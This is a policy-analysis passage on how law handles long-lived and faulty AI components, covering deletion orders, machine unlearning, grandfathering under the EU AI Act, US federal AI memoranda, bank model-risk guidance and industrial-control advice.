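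Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. The commission's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is closer to the case of a faulty component, because the company's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and staff had followed or searched some of them. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years. It also required the company to delete the images and any models built from them, and to tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

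Deletion orders are easy to understand, and they stop a company from profiting from data it should not have had. But they work only for models that somebody can identify. They also don't correct past decisions, and if a company deletes the model and its logs before anyone has examined them, the people it accused may lose their evidence. A regulator could avoid this by ordering the company to immediately stop using the model and deposit a sealed copy with a third party until the claims are settled.

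Researchers have looked for ways to remove particular data from a model without training it all again, which they call machine unlearning. One exact method, which Bourtoule and colleagues proposed in 2021, divides the training data into separate parts, trains a small model on each and combines their answers. To forget one record, engineers retrain only the model that saw it. This works well for a single person's request but badly for a component that mislabelled data for years. With 20 parts and just 100 wrong labels scattered at random, the chance that a given part contains none is:

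0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

Almost every part would need retraining, so the method would save nothing.

Approximate methods adjust the finished model's weights until it stops giving the unwanted answers, but the model may still contain the information. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models treated with several such methods retained about 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. When the researchers quantised the models to four bits per weight, a routine step, the figure rose to 83 percent. Newer methods may pass this test, but an auditor would still have to consider which other routine changes might restore the old behaviour.

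Even if letters-4 forgot its wrong labels, the association would still have to train it on correct ones so that it could identify which letters in poor English are urgent.

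## Legal duties to keep records and to re-examine systems in use

Some of the kidney corrections relied on test results more than 16 years old, and many hospitals probably would not have looked for them if OPTN had not insisted. An organisation that discovers a faulty AI component in 2045 will also depend on whether anyone had to keep the component's records, and whether anyone had to check it without waiting for a complaint. Several laws and official policies now impose such duties, but some exempt the systems that have been running longest.

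### The case for and against exempting old systems

Grandfathering means exempting systems already in use from a new rule. The main argument for it is that organisations relied on the rules in force at the time. A council that bought a lawful scoring program in 2020 has planned its staffing and budget around it, and could not have met standards that nobody had written yet. Complying is also more expensive for an old system. The developers of a new model can record its training data as they go, while someone documenting an old one has to reconstruct the record, if that is still possible. Immediate enforcement would also fall hardest on early adopters, while organisations that had waited could buy a product that met the rules.

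The argument against grandfathering is that the oldest systems are usually the least examined, and any tests they passed were less demanding than today's. An exemption also gives owners a reason to keep old systems running. The US Clean Air Act set stricter limits for new power plants than for existing ones, and economists found that this encouraged utilities to delay replacing old plants.

Reliance and cost are good reasons to give owners more time, but they don't justify a permanent exemption for a system that can do serious harm. A lawmaker can accept both sides' arguments by exempting old systems until a fixed date. The European Union has set such a date for public authorities but not for private companies.

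### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include many that help decide who gets public benefits, credit or a job, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July according to the law firm Cooley, postponed these duties. Those for listed uses such as benefits and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. According to the amending law, the delay was needed because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

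Before selling a high-risk system, the vendor must write technical documentation that covers the system's design, training data and testing. Article 18 of the Act requires the vendor to keep it available to national authorities for ten years after the system goes on sale or into service. If the vendor goes bankrupt, each member state decides how the documentation will stay available. The buyer receives instructions for use but has no general right to the full documentation.

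The system must also be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The vendor and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. Other laws may require longer.

Article 72 requires the vendor to collect and analyse data on a system's performance, without being asked, for as long as it is in use. The organisations using the system have to report problems. The monitoring duty can last longer than the duty to keep documents. If a laboratory uses an analyser for 20 years, the vendor must still monitor it in year 15, although it could have thrown away the design documents in year 10. The EU had planned a compulsory template for vendors' monitoring plans, but the amending law replaces it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

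### Which old systems are exempt

Under Article 111, a high-risk system that was on sale or in use before the new duties start has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption usually has no end date, but high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The Act's bans, for example on certain kinds of social scoring, apply to systems of any age.

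The exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor that has lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can go on selling identical ones after it. For example, if a company sold its first AI-equipped blood analyser to a private laboratory in July 2028, it could sell the same model in 2038, and a customer could use it until 2058, without the AI Act's high-risk duties ever applying. Medical-device law would still apply. The postponement has also enlarged the exempt group by giving vendors of listed systems 16 more months to sell a first unit.

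The Act doesn't define a significant change in design. A recital, which explains the law but isn't binding, treats it as equivalent to a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the vendor did not plan for in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt older systems because they never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is no list of planned changes to compare a new one with.

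### A benefits score from 2019

Suppose a regional agency in an EU country bought a program in 2019 that scores applicants for emergency housing support by their estimated likelihood of becoming homeless. The program uses hundreds of decision trees fitted to past cases. The agency helps the applicants with the highest scores, so the program is a high-risk system.

| Date | What happens | Do the high-risk duties apply? |
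|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | The duties start for new systems | No, the program was already in use |
| 2028 | The vendor moves the program to a new server | Almost certainly not |
| 2029 | The vendor refits the trees to recent cases | Unclear |
| 2029 | The agency also uses the score to end support early | Unclear |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for public authorities arrives | Yes |

Refitting the trees doesn't change the program's inputs or general method, so the vendor could argue that the design is the same. A regulator could argue that the new trees will choose different people. This uncertainty gives the vendor an incentive to protect its exemption by leaving the model unchanged, even if the model was fitted to rents and wages from before 2019 and has become less accurate.

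Whether Article 111 covers the agency's new use is unclear for another reason. The article mentions only changes in design, while the original recital also mentions changes in intended purpose. The agency now uses the score to end people's support, which can do more harm than only deciding whom to help first, but the program has not changed.

By August 2030 the agency and the vendor both have to comply. If the vendor has closed by then, there may be nobody who can describe the training data. The agency could pay another company to test the program, reconstruct its documentation and take over the vendor's legal role, but replacing the program might be cheaper. The agency should therefore ask for the documents now, while the people who built the program can still answer questions.

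On a literal reading, the ten-year period for keeping documents began in 2019 and would end in 2029, before the duty to comply begins. A court would probably avoid that result, but the agency shouldn't rely on a court doing so.

A private lender that bought a credit score from the same vendor in 2019 would have no 2030 deadline. Data-protection and anti-discrimination laws would still apply to the lender, and a rejected applicant might get some answers by using them. But under the AI Act, neither the lender nor the vendor would have to document or monitor the score unless someone changed it.

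### Federal agencies in the United States

By contrast, US policy memorandum M-25-21 covers existing AI as well as new AI, so an agency can't avoid it by pointing to a model's age. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued the memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025.

The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. For each high-impact use, an agency has to follow seven minimum practices:

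- test the AI before deployment
- assess its likely impact, with a review by someone in the agency who did not help develop it
- monitor its performance and any harm it causes
- train the staff who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate

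Agencies that can't see a vendor's model may test it by sending it queries or by giving the vendor test data and asking for the results. The second method is weaker unless the agency can confirm that the vendor tested the model its customers use.

The term "significant modification" is also broader than in the EU Act, because it includes a change in a model's context or purpose that makes earlier evaluations misleading. Two IRS units took a model built for research audits and began using it to look for noncompliance. That could have counted as a significant modification, although nobody had altered the model.

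Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for each high-impact use. If a use did not comply, the agency had to stop it safely. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice after deciding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days, confirm it every year and, where the law allows, publish a summary. Small, temporary trials are exempt under certain conditions.

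Waivers could protect the most deeply buried models. If an agency can't pay benefits without a 30-year-old score, switching the score off would impede critical operations. The annual confirmation at least requires an official to make that argument again, which an automatic exemption does not.

After the deadline, FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had completed the work, some had reclassified uses so that the requirements no longer applied, others were still finishing, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Reclassification can be correct, since AI that only suggests which file to read first may not be a principal basis for a decision. But each agency decides for itself whether the requirements apply, which gives it an incentive to avoid the extra work. The Dutch organisations that classed so many of their systems as minimal-risk had a similar incentive.

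The memorandum is also easier to repeal than a law. It replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued only a year earlier. Agencies must publish compliance plans every two years, but only until 2036, which is soon relative to the life of a tax system. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by an old model can't use it to force an agency to investigate. It doesn't cover AI in national security systems, and its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products that contain AI, such as word processors.

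### Fifteen years of model rules for banks

US bank regulators have been asking banks to list and recheck their models since at least April 2011. That month, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve numbers SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017, mainly for banks with at least $1 billion in assets.

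The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024) calls for each bank to review every model at least once a year and to keep a single company-wide inventory that includes models in development and those recently retired. Each entry lists the model's purpose, its inputs and outputs, any other models it depends on, the people responsible, the dates of past and planned checks, and how long the bank expects the model to remain valid. The first federal AI inventories had no field for this expected period of validity.

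The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning that reviewers need the expertise to find a model's faults, a reason to look for them and enough authority to get them fixed. Banks should also track how often staff override a model, because frequent overrides suggest that it needs revising. For a vendor's model, the bank should obtain test results, monitor the model's performance on its own customers and plan for the vendor disappearing. Internal auditors check whether the bank's inventory of models is complete. These steps come closer to what a buried AI component needs than anything in the AI Act.

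There is little public evidence that banks' annual model reviews work. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders can't count the faulty models that the reviews have caught. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), an article by the law firm Orrick, reports that the guidance led to heavy spending on compliance and became more prescriptive in practice than regulators had intended. The spending suggests that banks took the guidance seriously, but it doesn't show that their models improved.

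A model can pass a review and still be wrong. In January 2012, nine months after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase's reviewers approved a new model for measuring the risk of a large trading portfolio. According to the bank's investigation, staff ran it by copying figures between spreadsheets by hand. The guidance had specifically warned about spreadsheets. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halved the result and made the portfolio look safer than it was. The bank lost about $6.2 billion on the portfolio, although the formula was only one of many causes. One case from the first year can't show what the reviews prevented at other banks or in later years.

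On 17 April 2026 the three regulators replaced the guidance with a much looser version. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), how often a bank checks a model depends on the model and its use. Keeping a model inventory is now only "common industry practice", and the description of the inventory no longer mentions retired models. The regulators expect the new version to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

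The regulators have a reasonable case for matching the work to the risk. A yearly review of a model that forecasts demand for office supplies wastes time that reviewers could spend on models that set loan terms. But the new version also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing quickly. Regulators still expect banks to manage the risks of these systems, but for now there is no specific guidance of this kind for them. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin to banks, says the regulators plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

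The new definition may also leave out some of the oldest models. If the hypothetical bank with the 1987 loan table were American, the old definition would have covered the table, because it uses statistics to turn facts about an applicant into a number. The new definition covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical theory behind them. The table adds up three numbers. Its weights came from a statistical analysis, but if the bank has lost the statistician's report, the table looks like an ordinary rule. Poor records therefore make it easier to conclude that the table isn't a model. The regulators also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring, which addressed this type of model directly.

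### AI in industrial control systems

Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitors and controls physical processes, such as pumping water and transmitting power. In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025). Following its advice is voluntary.

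The agencies recommend that operators list their AI components and everything that relies on them. The hypothetical electricity company might have found its undeclared purchasing program this way. Operators should also log the AI's inputs and outputs, and record which decisions the AI made so that investigators can distinguish them from decisions made by people or other machines.

Much of the advice concerns vendors. Operators should negotiate contracts that let them switch AI features off and that require the vendor to explain what AI its product contains, supply a bill of materials and say where any models run. The vendor should also warn customers if it learns that the AI can give bad advice or take inappropriate action. But a utility that installed its pumps in 2015 has little bargaining power left to get these terms, and the vendor may no longer exist.

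The agencies also tell operators to plan how to bypass or replace the AI, and to set limits beyond which the system returns to ordinary automation or manual control. Operators could then disconnect any faulty model before anyone understood the fault. But manual control, which Russian and Ukrainian power stations fell back on during Y2K, works only if people still know how to do it. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may lose these skills, so a fallback that worked in the first year might fail in the twentieth unless staff practise it.

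The advice focuses on machine learning and language models, although the agencies say operators may also apply it to older statistical methods. EU law might not cover some of the AI that utilities use. In electricity and water supply, the AI Act's high-risk category covers safety components, and the 2026 amendments exclude AI that a vendor intends solely for purposes such as efficiency or performance. A model that predicts transformer failures could fall outside the category if its vendor sells it only to save on maintenance, even though a failed transformer can start a fire.

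### Records that expire before the system does

The AI Act requires a vendor to keep a model's documents for ten years. If the model were sold with a system that ran for 60 years, like the oldest on GAO's modernisation list, nobody would have to keep its documents for the last 50. Six months of logs would cover about 2 percent of the life of even the youngest system on that list. None of the American documents gives a fixed number of years.

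| Regime | Who has to look again | Minimum time for keeping records | Arrangement it covers least |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The vendor, while the system is in use | Documentation 10 years, logs 6 months | Vendor-embedded models of a type first sold to private buyers before the duties start |
| US federal memorandum | The agency | None stated | Vendor-embedded models in common commercial products |
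| Bank guidance, 2011 to 2026 | The bank, at least once a year | None stated | Vendor-embedded models whose makers withhold code and data |
| Bank guidance since April 2026 | The bank, as often as it thinks necessary | None stated | Provider-served language models |
| Industrial control advice | The operator, if it chooses to | None stated | Vendor-embedded models in equipment already installed |

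These regimes work best for held models, because the organisation that has to re-examine them also has the files. But the buyer of a vendor-embedded model often needs the system for longer than the vendor has to keep its records.

The AI Act's ten-year record-keeping period starts when the system goes on sale or into service. Lawmakers could instead start it when the last customer stops using the system. The extra storage would cost vendors little because technical documents take up almost no space, but vendors would need some way to find out who still used an old product. If a copy were deposited with a third party, it would survive the vendor's bankruptcy.

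Keeping every log that long is harder to justify, because logs can contain medical histories, bank details and private letters that thieves could steal. The housing agency in the invented case could keep each applicant's inputs, score and decision, with access tightly restricted, and delete the rest after a year or two. It could then recalculate an old score if it had also kept a working copy of the model.
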